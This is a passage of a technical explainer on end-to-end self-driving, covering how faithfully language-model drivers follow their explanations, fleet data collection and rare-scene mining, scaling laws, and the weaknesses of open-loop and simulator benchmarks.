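AutoVLA, a 2025 model that outputs its plan as tokens, depends more on the presence of text than on its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to meaning: rewriting the decision in its explanation moved the end of the plan by about 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. But deleting the explanation changed the plan barely more than rewording it did. A false explanation can therefore push the plan off course, but the model's own explanation usually adds little to what the decoder already gets from the images and the car's motion.

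According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response may come from its reinforcement learning, which the released Alpamayo 1 did not have. NVIDIA also lists a newer language model in version 1.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Manalu and colleagues then checked unaltered explanations that mentioned left or right. AutoVLA's plan ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. Alpamayo's figure probably understates the agreement, because many of its explanations concern a nudge around an obstacle. NVIDIA defines a nudge as temporary, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the plan. On a bend, following the road can also leave the car on the other side.

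In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary obstacle in the lane in CARLA, and 58% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans ran into it. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image data whether an obstacle was there, so the model had not missed it.

The model's inputs were removed one at a time on real recordings to find out what controlled the planned speed. Removing the car's past motion changed the plan's forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the explanation had the smallest effect. In another CARLA test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of explanations calling for a stop from 10% to 99%, but changed the distance the car planned to cover by only 0.41 metres. The model, which has 10 billion weights, seems to have the copycat problem.

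The failure persisted in closed loop. In 24 AlpaSim scenes, Cercola and colleagues put a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car, far enough away for gentle braking to prevent a collision. The share of drives with a front collision rose from about a quarter to about four fifths. In a separate set of 24 scenes, where the vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it, the car hit it in 13.

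They then gave the decoder the obstacle's exact position and added a term that pushed the plan away from it. Without retraining, collisions in those 24 scenes fell to zero. The decoder could plan a stop, but the information about the obstacle had too little influence on its plans.

Other models show a similar separation between reasoning and planning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without certain inputs. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary, planning could stay good without written reasoning or even images, but got worse without the other information supplied as text. Chembu and colleagues found no correlation across models between answering causal questions well and planning accurate trajectories. Good answers are therefore poor evidence of good driving, though this comparison doesn't show whether any one model follows its own reasoning.

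### A much smaller policy in the same simulator

The KE:SAI policy that outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim has 68 million weights, about 1/150 as many as either. It produces no explanations and did not start from a language model. Its training took less than a day on eight NVIDIA H100 processors and, unlike Alpamayo 1.5's, included no reinforcement learning.

The result shows that a network doesn't need a language model to do well in this simulator, but it can't show that language models are useless for driving. The small policy's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, so it had been trained on reconstructed images. Its optional target points may also describe the route more precisely than Alpamayo 1.5's text instructions. The comparison did not include Alpamayo 2 Super.

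The choice of scenes also matters, because AlpaSim's score counts departures from the road and close encounters over short drives, and a policy can avoid both without being able to interpret a police officer's gestures. If web knowledge helps mainly in rare scenes, an average over hundreds of reconstructed drives could easily hide the benefit. But researchers still have to demonstrate that benefit in closed-loop driving, and a useful driver must first handle simple hazards such as Cercola and colleagues' stopped vehicle.

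### Speed and memory in the car

On a powerful workstation processor, Alpamayo 1 needed 99 milliseconds per plan, including 70 to write a 40-token explanation. If it had also written the trajectory as tokens, each plan would have taken 312 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 4 metres.

Processing the images also takes a lot of computation. NVIDIA's standard method turns a 448-by-280-pixel image into 160 tokens, so four frames from each of seven cameras would produce 4,480 tokens. An alternative method reduced this to 8 tokens per image, or 224 in total, with no loss of open-loop accuracy.

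Alpamayo 2 Super is too big for a car's computer. Its 34 billion weights take up 68 GB at two bytes each, and NVIDIA measured peak memory use of more than 70 GB on an H100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB. NVIDIA therefore intends it as a teacher for distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Waymo also uses teacher and student models to save computing power in its cars.

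At a conference in September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that the version for cars would have about 2 billion weights, according to the event report *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026). Engineers will also store each weight with fewer bits. At one byte per weight, the model would need about 2 GB. The published scores are for the 34-billion-weight teacher model, so the smaller student model will need its own tests, especially in the rare scenes that motivated the use of a language model.

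## Collecting fleet data and finding rare scenes

A policy learns very little from most recorded driving. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of Waymo's recordings in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. The Waymo car was the only road user moving in about half of them, and in another quarter the other road users may have been too far away to affect it. A company with a large fleet therefore has to search its recordings for the few scenes that are useful for training.

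### The fleet data engine

A fleet data engine is a cycle in which cars in use record selected situations and the company retrains its network on them. Tesla's is the best known, because its customers' cars all carry cameras. The cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. The company sends a network to the cars.
2. Small programs in the cars, called triggers, watch for events of interest.
3. The cars upload short clips of those events.
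4. People and large networks label the clips, or discard the ones that show poor driving.
5. The company adds the rest to its training data and retrains the network.
6. Engineers test the new network on clips that earlier versions got wrong, and then in cars without giving it control.
7. The company sends the new network to the cars, and the cycle starts again.

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, explains how a trigger can work. Suppose the network in the cars has trouble with tunnel exits. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand example images and train a small classifier to recognize a tunnel exit. The classifier takes the output of a late layer of the network the car already runs, rather than processing the camera image from scratch, so it needs little extra computing. Tesla can send it to the cars without changing the driving software.

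The car uploads a clip if the classifier's score passes a threshold and other conditions hold. These can include the car's location and whether an automated driving feature was recently disengaged. The car may also be limited to one clip every 30 minutes. It sends speed, steering and braking data with the clip. A patent describes designs that a company wants to protect, so this one doesn't prove that Tesla uses all of the designs in it.

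Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in a 2021 talk that the fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. Seven rounds of the cycle had produced one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. Tesla used this data to train a vision network to work without radar, so the labels described objects and their motion. A driving policy needs less labelling because the driver's path is the training target, but someone still has to decide whether the driver is worth copying.

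For a driving policy, a takeover is an obvious trigger, since it often means the driver disliked what the car was doing. Hard braking is another, since it can reveal a hazard the driver noticed late. The car can also compare the network's plan with what the driver did and upload the clip if the two differ a lot.

Engineers can make such a comparison in shadow mode, where a network runs in the car without controlling it. A viewer's notes on Tesla's 2019 Autonomy Day, posted in *Tesla Live Stream*, a forum thread started by kiddz, list shadow mode, triggers and the data engine as the three parts of the company's fleet learning. Shadow mode lets engineers try a new network on millions of kilometres of real road at no risk. But it is an open-loop test, so it can't show how the network's own errors would build up. A disagreement between the network and the driver also doesn't show which was right,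 and sometimes both choices were fine.

Tesla's more recent statements are mostly about quantity. In October, Merritt (2025) summarized a talk in which Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, said that the fleet can provide 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, by codecompass00, put the fleet at more than 5 million cars, which works out to at most 53 minutes per car a day. This is about as long as one would expect people to drive, so the figure probably describes everything the cars could record, not what they upload. The million videos of 2021 add up to only about 2,800 hours, which the whole fleet would drive in less than a minute at the 2025 rate.

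All these figures for triggers, clips and hours come from Tesla alone.

### The arithmetic of rare events

If an event occurs once in 100,000 km, cars have to drive 100 million km, on average, to record 1,000 examples of it. A test fleet of 500 cars, each covering 200 km a day, would take almost three years to drive that far. A million customers' cars averaging 40 km a day would take two and a half days.

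The main argument for using customers' cars is a good one: a large fleet encounters rare events often. Tesla's *Article 39*, a company document on its safety evidence, says that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) covered nearly 2 billion miles (about 3.2 billion km) in 2025. Over that distance, an event that happens once every 100,000 km would occur some 32,000 times.

However, the cars also have to recognize the event. At an average of 36 km/h, a ten-second clip covers 100 metres, so 100 million km contain a billion clips. If a trigger fires wrongly on one clip in a thousand, it produces a million useless clips along with the 1,000 good ones. Checking them by hand at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours. A large fleet can encounter enough rare events, but its volume of data makes accurate triggers and automatic filtering more important.

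Triggers also capture only the scenes someone has thought to look for. A takeover trigger is broader than a tunnel-exit classifier, but it misses mistakes by the car that the driver didn't react to.

### Choosing which drivers to copy

A customer fleet records bad driving as well as good. According to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted by Greenspun (2023), Tesla had labellers grade how well the driver had handled each situation, and trained only on the good examples. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". By early 2023, the team had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. It found that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips. There is no outside check on these claims, and Tesla has an interest in saying that only a company with a large fleet can succeed.

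Waymo can control the quality of its drivers more directly. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how performance grows with data, used only trips on which the company's own safety drivers drove manually.

Stop signs show why the choice of training data matters. The law requires a full stop, but many drivers slow down, look and roll through. Suppose 80% of drivers cross the line at 5 km/h and 20% stop. A network trained on squared error learns to cross at the average speed, 4 km/h, and never stops. A network that learns the full distribution of behaviour stops 20% of the time. To get a policy that always stops, engineers have to find examples of full stops and train mainly on those.

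Even then, a network trained on these examples may learn to stop for other cars and ignore the sign, since drivers probably make many of their full stops because another car is crossing. The collection therefore also has to include full stops at empty intersections, which are likely to be the hardest to find.

Tesla's best-documented rolling stops, though, came from a feature rather than from imitation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) dates the "rolling stop" function to a software release of October 2020. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, explains that under certain conditions the function let the car enter an all-way stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla agreed to remove it in January 2022 after two meetings with NHTSA, and the recall covered 53,822 cars. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Musk said that "there were no safety issues" because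 the car rolled through slowly and only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians.

Tesla could switch the function off, but a policy that has learned from recordings to roll through stop signs has no such function. Engineers have to change the training data, penalize the behaviour in training or check the plan before the car follows it. A second recall in February 2023 covered all 362,758 cars with the software, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the reasons.

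Selecting good drivers also leaves even fewer recoveries in the recordings, so the training needs more of them from another source.

### Mining by difficulty

Bronstein and colleagues picked out useful scenes without writing a trigger for each kind. Waymo regularly tests new versions of its planner by running them in simulations of recorded scenes. The team collected 5,600 simulations in which the planner had caused a collision or a near miss and 80,000 in which it had not. They then trained a network to predict the outcome from the recorded scene alone, and its prediction gave each scene a difficulty score between 0 and 1. Computing the score is much faster than simulating the scene.

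The scores came from planners other than the policy the team wanted to train. The policy learned partly by behavior cloning and partly by driving in simulation while a second network learned to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving. The full training set had more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into five million ten-second scenes. The team trained ten policies on each selection of scenes and tested them in closed-loop simulation on 20,000 ordinary scenes.

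| Training scenes | Collisions | All failures | Distance covered, relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| A tenth, with more and more weight on hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Failures include leaving the road or the route. A policy trained on a random tenth of the data did as well as one trained on the full set, so the other 12,600 hours made no measurable difference. But all the policies trained for the same number of steps, and a larger network trained for longer might have benefited more from the full set.

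Training only on the hardest scenes made the policy worse at easy ones. The best method weighted all groups equally at first and by their average difficulty at the end, when the hardest tenth came up about 44 times as often as the easiest tenth. With a tenth of the data, it reduced collisions by about 15% compared with training on everything. This gain is useful but modest, and the difference in total failures is less than twice its standard error. The evidence that training only on easy scenes does harm is much clearer.

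Difficulty isn't the only possible measure. In their survey of training methods, Xu and colleagues sum up the value of a scene s as

V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s) + w_d D(s)

R is the physical risk in the scene, U is how uncertain the current network is about the scene, and D is how much the scene differs from the existing training data. The weights w set how much each term counts. U falls once the network has learned to handle the scene, so engineers have to recalculate the values after each round of training.

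### Waymo's public dataset of rare scenes

Outside researchers rarely see what such a search finds. Waymo released a set of these scenes in 2025, which *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes. Each of the 4,021 scenes lasts 20 seconds and includes video from eight cameras, the car's speed and past path, and a command to go left, right or straight. Researchers get 2,037 scenes for training and 479 for validation, and Waymo hides the end of each of the other 1,505 for testing.

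The scenes fall into 11 groups:

- construction zones
- intersections
- pedestrians
- cyclists
- manoeuvres on multi-lane roads
- manoeuvres on single-lane roads
- vehicles cutting in
- debris and animals on the road
- special vehicles, such as an ambulance that the car has to pull over for
- "spotlight" scenes, chosen individually
- everything else

Waymo's software already labels the objects, lanes and predicted movements in its recordings, so the team could write rules for most groups, such as an oncoming vehicle that crosses the car's path. For unusual objects, they had Gemini search the recordings. The method selected 6,888 miles from 6.4 million miles of driving, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the original driving.

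That is rare, but not extremely so. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three miles of such driving. Much rarer events, like the once-in-100,000-km event above, can't appear often enough in 4,021 scenes for a network to learn much about each kind. The dataset is more valuable as a test, and Waymo had people rate alternative paths in each scene for that purpose.

Results on it also suggest that adding ordinary data from elsewhere doesn't reliably improve performance. HMVLM, a language-model driver trained only on these scenes, scored 7.74 out of 10, while AutoVLA, which also trained on two other public datasets, scored 7.56. The two also differ in other ways, including how they learn to write their reasoning.

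### Scaling laws for driving

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a network's error falls as its training grows. For the amount of data x, it often has the form

E = βxᶜ + E∞

where c is negative and E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If E∞ is zero, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage.

Three groups have fitted scaling laws to companies' driving data. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from NVIDIA, and Baniodeh and colleagues used recordings from Waymo.

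| Study | Training data | Open-loop error | Closed-loop driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million clips (about 30,000 hours) | Fell by about 12% with each doubling | Navigation and efficiency kept improving, but gains in safety and comfort slowed |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Fell towards a floor | Stopped improving after 256 hours |
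| Baniodeh and colleagues | Up to 447,000 hours | Fell steadily with more computing, and began to flatten | Failures kept falling |

At Li Auto, Zheng and colleagues fitted the power law E = 0.6833x^(−0.188), which has no constant term. In closed-loop tests, safety gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. The researchers suggest that small improvements in matching the human driver's path stop affecting safety in most scenes.

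They had more success with targeted data. They added examples of two kinds of scene that their network handled badly, both involving moves between main roads and side roads, while keeping the total at 2 million clips. Raising the number for one kind from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error on those scenes by 33%. By their own formula, the same reduction from ordinary data would take about eight times the total, or roughly 14 million more clips. The comparison strongly favours searching for the right clips, though it is rough because the formula describes the average over all scenes, and the result is open-loop.

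More data did help with combinations the network had never seen. The team removed all clips of cars passing an obstacle on a highway. A network trained on 50,000 of the remaining clips did badly on such scenes, while one trained on 2 million did better on them than on similar scenes it had trained on. It had apparently combined what it learned from highway driving with what it learned from passing obstacles at low speed.

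Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a network that plans three seconds ahead from a single front camera. They fitted its error as E = 1.358x^(−0.396) + 0.543, where x is hours of training data and the error at 16 hours is set to 1. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. The team calculated that a 1% improvement would take another 4,000 hours and a 5% improvement another 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because a fit to sets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192.

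The network's size accounted for part of the floor. A version with 31.5 million weights instead of 18.4 million needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's best result. But the larger network didn't help in closed loop. On simulated highways with little traffic, the car drove about 1 km on average before leaving the road, and training on more than 256 hours of data didn't increase that distance. The team attributes this partly to distribution shift and recommends recovery examples or closed-loop training. The simulator's artificial images may also have contributed, although adjusting the training images to look more like them didn't help.

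At Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks with up to 118 million weights to predict the movements of up to eight road users at once. They found that as training computation increases, the best network size grows about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. With ten times as much computation, the best network has roughly four times as many weights and trains on almost three times as many examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation. Their small size suits cars, which have limited computing power, but they need a lot of data for their size.

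The team then briefly trained these networks to drive along a route, and those whose original training had used more computing failed less often in closed-loop simulation. This is the best evidence that scaling improves driving and not just prediction, but it has limits. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so the measure partly rewards imitation. Network size and data grew together, so the result doesn't show what more data alone would do. The networks also received a map and a list of road users instead of camera images, so unfamiliar views could not confuse them.

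Fleet recordings also let models learn from the driving of other people the cars film. Baniodeh and colleagues estimated that ten miles of observing another road user are as useful as two to three miles of direct demonstration. They note that all the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from other sources could be less useful.

The way a network chooses its plan may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared two planners in closed-loop simulation after training them on five datasets, each about twice as large as the last. The planner that outputs a single trajectory improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planner was slightly worse with little data but was still improving at the same rate on the largest set. This fits Naumann and colleagues' result,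 since their network also outputs a single trajectory, whereas Waymo's samples 128 and picks one. The largest set was small by industry standards, so the diffusion planner may also level off with more data.

Networks that generate driving video follow scaling laws too. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion weights came within 3.6% of the error predicted before its training, and that repeating the same recordings worked about as well as adding new ones. Better video could improve the simulators used to train driving policies, but the policies themselves may still need more data.

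### What more data does not repair

KE:SAI reports that NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving, selected from what was probably more than a million. KE:SAI's own policy did better in AlpaSim with about 1,800 hours of public recordings, or about 1/44 as much data. This shows that a team can make up for a very large difference in data, at least in that simulator. KE:SAI concentrated on preventing shortcuts. The two networks are too different for the comparison to show that the other 78,000 hours were useless.

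More of the same data does not remove such shortcuts, and in the NoCrash experiments it sometimes made the driving worse. A larger dataset also does not change how the people in it drive, so a network trained on ten times as many rolling stops will still roll through stop signs.

More human driving also adds few examples of recovery from the policy's own mistakes, but a supervised fleet can supply some. When a person takes over from the network, the clip starts in a situation that the network's driving led to and shows what a human did next. This resembles DAgger, with customers as the experts. But the customer labels only what happens after the takeover, so the recording has no correct actions to copy for the seconds before it, when the mistake began.

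## Testing a learned driver before it goes on the road

After retraining a policy on new fleet data, engineers need to know whether it drives better than the old one. The easiest check is an open-loop test, which measures how far the policy's planned path is from the human driver's. For years researchers ranked end-to-end networks this way, but the scores turned out to be a poor guide to how well the networks drove. Most of these tests used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore.

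### How a small average error can hide a crash

Suppose a human is driving at 10 m/s when the car ahead brakes, and the human brakes at 3 m/s². In 3 seconds the human's car covers 10 × 3 − ½ × 3 × 3² = 16.5 metres. A policy that predicts a constant speed gives 30 metres, an error of 13.5 metres. Had it been driving, it would probably have hit the car ahead.

If a policy fails to brake in time and crashes in one of 100 clips, with an error of 13.5 metres at 3 seconds, but matches the human perfectly in the other 99, its average error at 3 seconds is only 0.135 metres. A second policy that always brakes in time but drives 20 cm further left than the human has an average error of 0.2 metres, so ranking by average error places it below the policy that crashes.

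### Forty-five networks in CARLA

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well a network's errors on recordings predict its driving. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, varying the amount of data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), the number of layers, the loss and other settings. The networks controlled only the steering, and an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. Each network then attempted 25 trips through traffic, and the researchers compared its success rate with its steering error on recordings.

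In a new town and new weather, squared steering error correlated with driving success at a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This figure excludes the half of the results with the largest errors. Narrowing the range this way tends to weaken a correlation, but the narrower comparison is still relevant because engineers usually have to choose among networks that all look reasonable.

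Improving the test recordings raised the correlation more than improving the formula did. Adding steering noise to the test drives raised it to 0.54. Adding images from two cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77, because these images show the road roughly as it would look from a car that had gone off course. With the single forward camera and no noise, the best formula, which measured only whether the network and the expert agreed on left, straight or right, reached 0.65.

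Two of the networks had similar errors on recordings, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The first typically turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and such mistakes are too brief to affect the average error much. Since the expert controlled the speed, the experiment could not reveal failures to brake, like the one in the example above.

### Doing well on nuScenes without cameras

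*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tests the benchmark with AD-MLP, a network that uses no cameras. Its input is 21 numbers: 12 for the car's recent path, six for its velocity and acceleration, and three for the route command. Its plans were 0.29 metres from the human driver's path on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, which uses cameras.

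AD-MLP's input included a command that revealed part of the answer. The command was "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than 2 metres to that side in the next three seconds. Without the command, the average error was 0.35 metres.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the recent path, because a human had driven it, but kept the command. They called this version Ego-MLP. They also added a measure, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road.

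| Planner | Distance from the human's path | Collisions | Crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD, with the car's motion as an input | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, without the car's motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

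VAD could no longer detect any objects or lanes when given blank images, but its plans were on average only 9 cm further from the human's path. The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where the car's present motion is enough to predict the next three seconds. A model with the copycat problem can therefore score well on this benchmark.

UniAD does better than Ego-MLP on the road-edge measure, so its cameras were contributing something that the usual measures missed. UniAD's final correction, which moves the plan away from other road users, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of plans crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

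The new measure also has a weakness, because a plan can score better by covering little distance. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, its planned paths covered almost no distance, so they crossed the road edge only half as often.

### A rule-based planner wins in closed loop

nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, allows both kinds of test on the same scenes. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives for 15 seconds while the other cars either replay their recorded movements or react by a simple rule. There are no camera images. Every planner receives an exact map and the exact positions of other road users.

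Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners with hand-written ones on 1,118 of these scenes. Their starting point was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that follows the centre of the lane and sets the acceleration to

a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. With a = 1 m/s², v = 10 m/s, v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and s* = 10 metres, the car speeds up gently at a gap of 20 metres and brakes at 3.2 m/s² at a gap of 5 metres.

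Their own planner, PDM-Closed, runs this formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane. It simulates the 15 resulting paths for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and follows the one that scores best for safety, progress and comfort. If that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
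|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planners that best predicted the human's path were among the worst drivers. PDM-Open, which has the best open-loop score of any planner, receives only the centre line of its route and its own motion, with no information about other cars. Dauner and colleagues also tested a version without the centre line. Adding two seconds of past motion to its input raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its score in traffic that reacted to it from 51 to 38.

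A hybrid planner built on PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked entries on both open-loop and closed-loop scores. The simulator's steering controller never uses the plan beyond its first two seconds, and the hybrid's learned network adjusted only that later part. In a later version, this adjustment doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the simulated car drove.

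These results are strong evidence against relying on open-loop scores, but weaker evidence that rule-based planners drive better than neural networks. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score, and it never has to recognize anything in an image. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), it cannot change lanes and tends to be too cautious. Even the human's drive scored only 80 in reacting traffic, probably because a replayed car can't respond when other cars depart from the recording.

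### NAVSIM: checking one plan against the traffic

nuPlan can't test a network that drives from camera images, because it has no images for places the recorded car never went. NAVSIM avoids the problem by asking for only one plan per scene. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes how the network receives real images and plans four seconds ahead. The software then simulates the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

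NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the road. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of what PDM-Closed could safely have made, TTC is 1 if the car never comes close to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92. A car that doesn't move can still score 7/12, or 0.58.

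The benchmark's developers also removed easy scenes, in which a program that keeps a constant speed and heading scored above 80%, and scenes in which the human scored below 80%. This lowered the program's score from 79% to 22% and raised the human's from 91% to 95%.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. For the eight networks with results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90. In another comparison of seven networks, including three of those eight, distance from the human driver's path did not predict the driving score. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven, 0.73 metres, but a driving score of 38, while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and scored 66.

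The progress term predicted closed-loop results better than the collision term did (0.83 against 0.45). All eight networks had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which left little variation to correlate, so the lower figure doesn't show that collisions are unimportant. SafeDrive had the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. Eight networks are too few to treat 0.90 as a reliable figure, especially since newer networks tend to be better on both tests.

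Because the network plans only once, NAVSIM can't show whether its errors would build up. The second version, which its developers call pseudo-simulation, partly addresses this by adding artificial images from positions near the recorded path, with the car shifted or turned. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the network plans first from the real image and then from the artificial ones, and that the follow-up plans that start closest to where the first one ended count most. If the first plan scores 0.9 and two follow-up plans score 0.8 and 0.3, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the total is 0.9 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3), or about 0.61.

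The second stage is much harder. In Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' tests of their speed-scoring planner, CLAP-AD, the unmodified network they started from had a collision score of 96.6 from the recorded positions and 79.9 from the artificial ones. Flaws in the artificial images may account for some of the drop, but we would expect a drop from a network that has had little practice off the human's path. Even this stage doesn't test how the car would continue driving after carrying out its second plan.

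### Bench2Drive and its faults

CARLA allows fully closed-loop testing, in which the simulated world responds to the driver's actions, but its images are artificial. Its public leaderboards and Bench2Drive use the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

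Route length strongly affects this score. Suppose a policy always finishes the route but hits another vehicle once per kilometre on average, at random. It would average about 94 on routes of 150 metres, roughly the length of Bench2Drive's, and about 2 on routes of 10 km. Short routes make it easy to isolate one difficulty at a time, such as merging or a pedestrian stepping out, but a policy can score high on them and still crash often.

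Slow driving lowers the driving score under CARLA's own rules, whereas Bench2Drive usually reports it separately. Hydra-NeXt scores 66 under CARLA's rules and 74 under Bench2Drive's, so comparing scores from two papers can be misleading if they used different rules.

In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort measure mostly rewards cars for standing still. The software divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and their rates of change stay within limits taken from human driving. A stationary car is always within those limits, so a stuck car adds a comfortable segment every second.

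Programming errors made a moving car fail almost every time. The software was written for 10 measurements per second, but CARLA records 20, which doubled some of the values. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large.

Across eight driving systems, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97. VAD and UniAD had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and were stationary almost half the time. The PGS method scored 12 for comfort, compared with 46 for VAD, but this may be mostly because PGS got stuck less often.

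Correcting the programming errors reduced the correlation only to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length, so that a stationary car scores nothing, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

The comfort measure doesn't count towards the driving score, but the standard controller that steers towards the target point affects that score. With that controller and the mismatched target points corrected, UniAD scored 38 and VAD 46 across all 220 routes. In published results with the standard set-up, UniAD scored higher, with 46 to VAD's 42.

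### Driving through reconstructed streets

HUGSIM and AlpaSim, which use three-dimensional reconstructions of real streets, are the closest substitutes researchers have for a road test. Their images resemble those of a real camera, at least near the recorded path.

HUGSIM takes its scoring from NAVSIM. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, it still scores the path the policy predicts rather than the one the car drives. A policy could therefore get credit for a good plan that its controller failed to follow.

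AlpaSim came with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, according to NVIDIA, or five hours of driving. If a policy drove through all of them without a collision, and the scenes were a random sample of ordinary driving, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate would be about 3/900. That is one collision in 300 scenes, or one every 100 minutes, so a policy could get a perfect result and still be a terrible driver. Choosing difficult scenes makes the test more demanding, but the result then no longer estimates the collision rate in ordinary driving.

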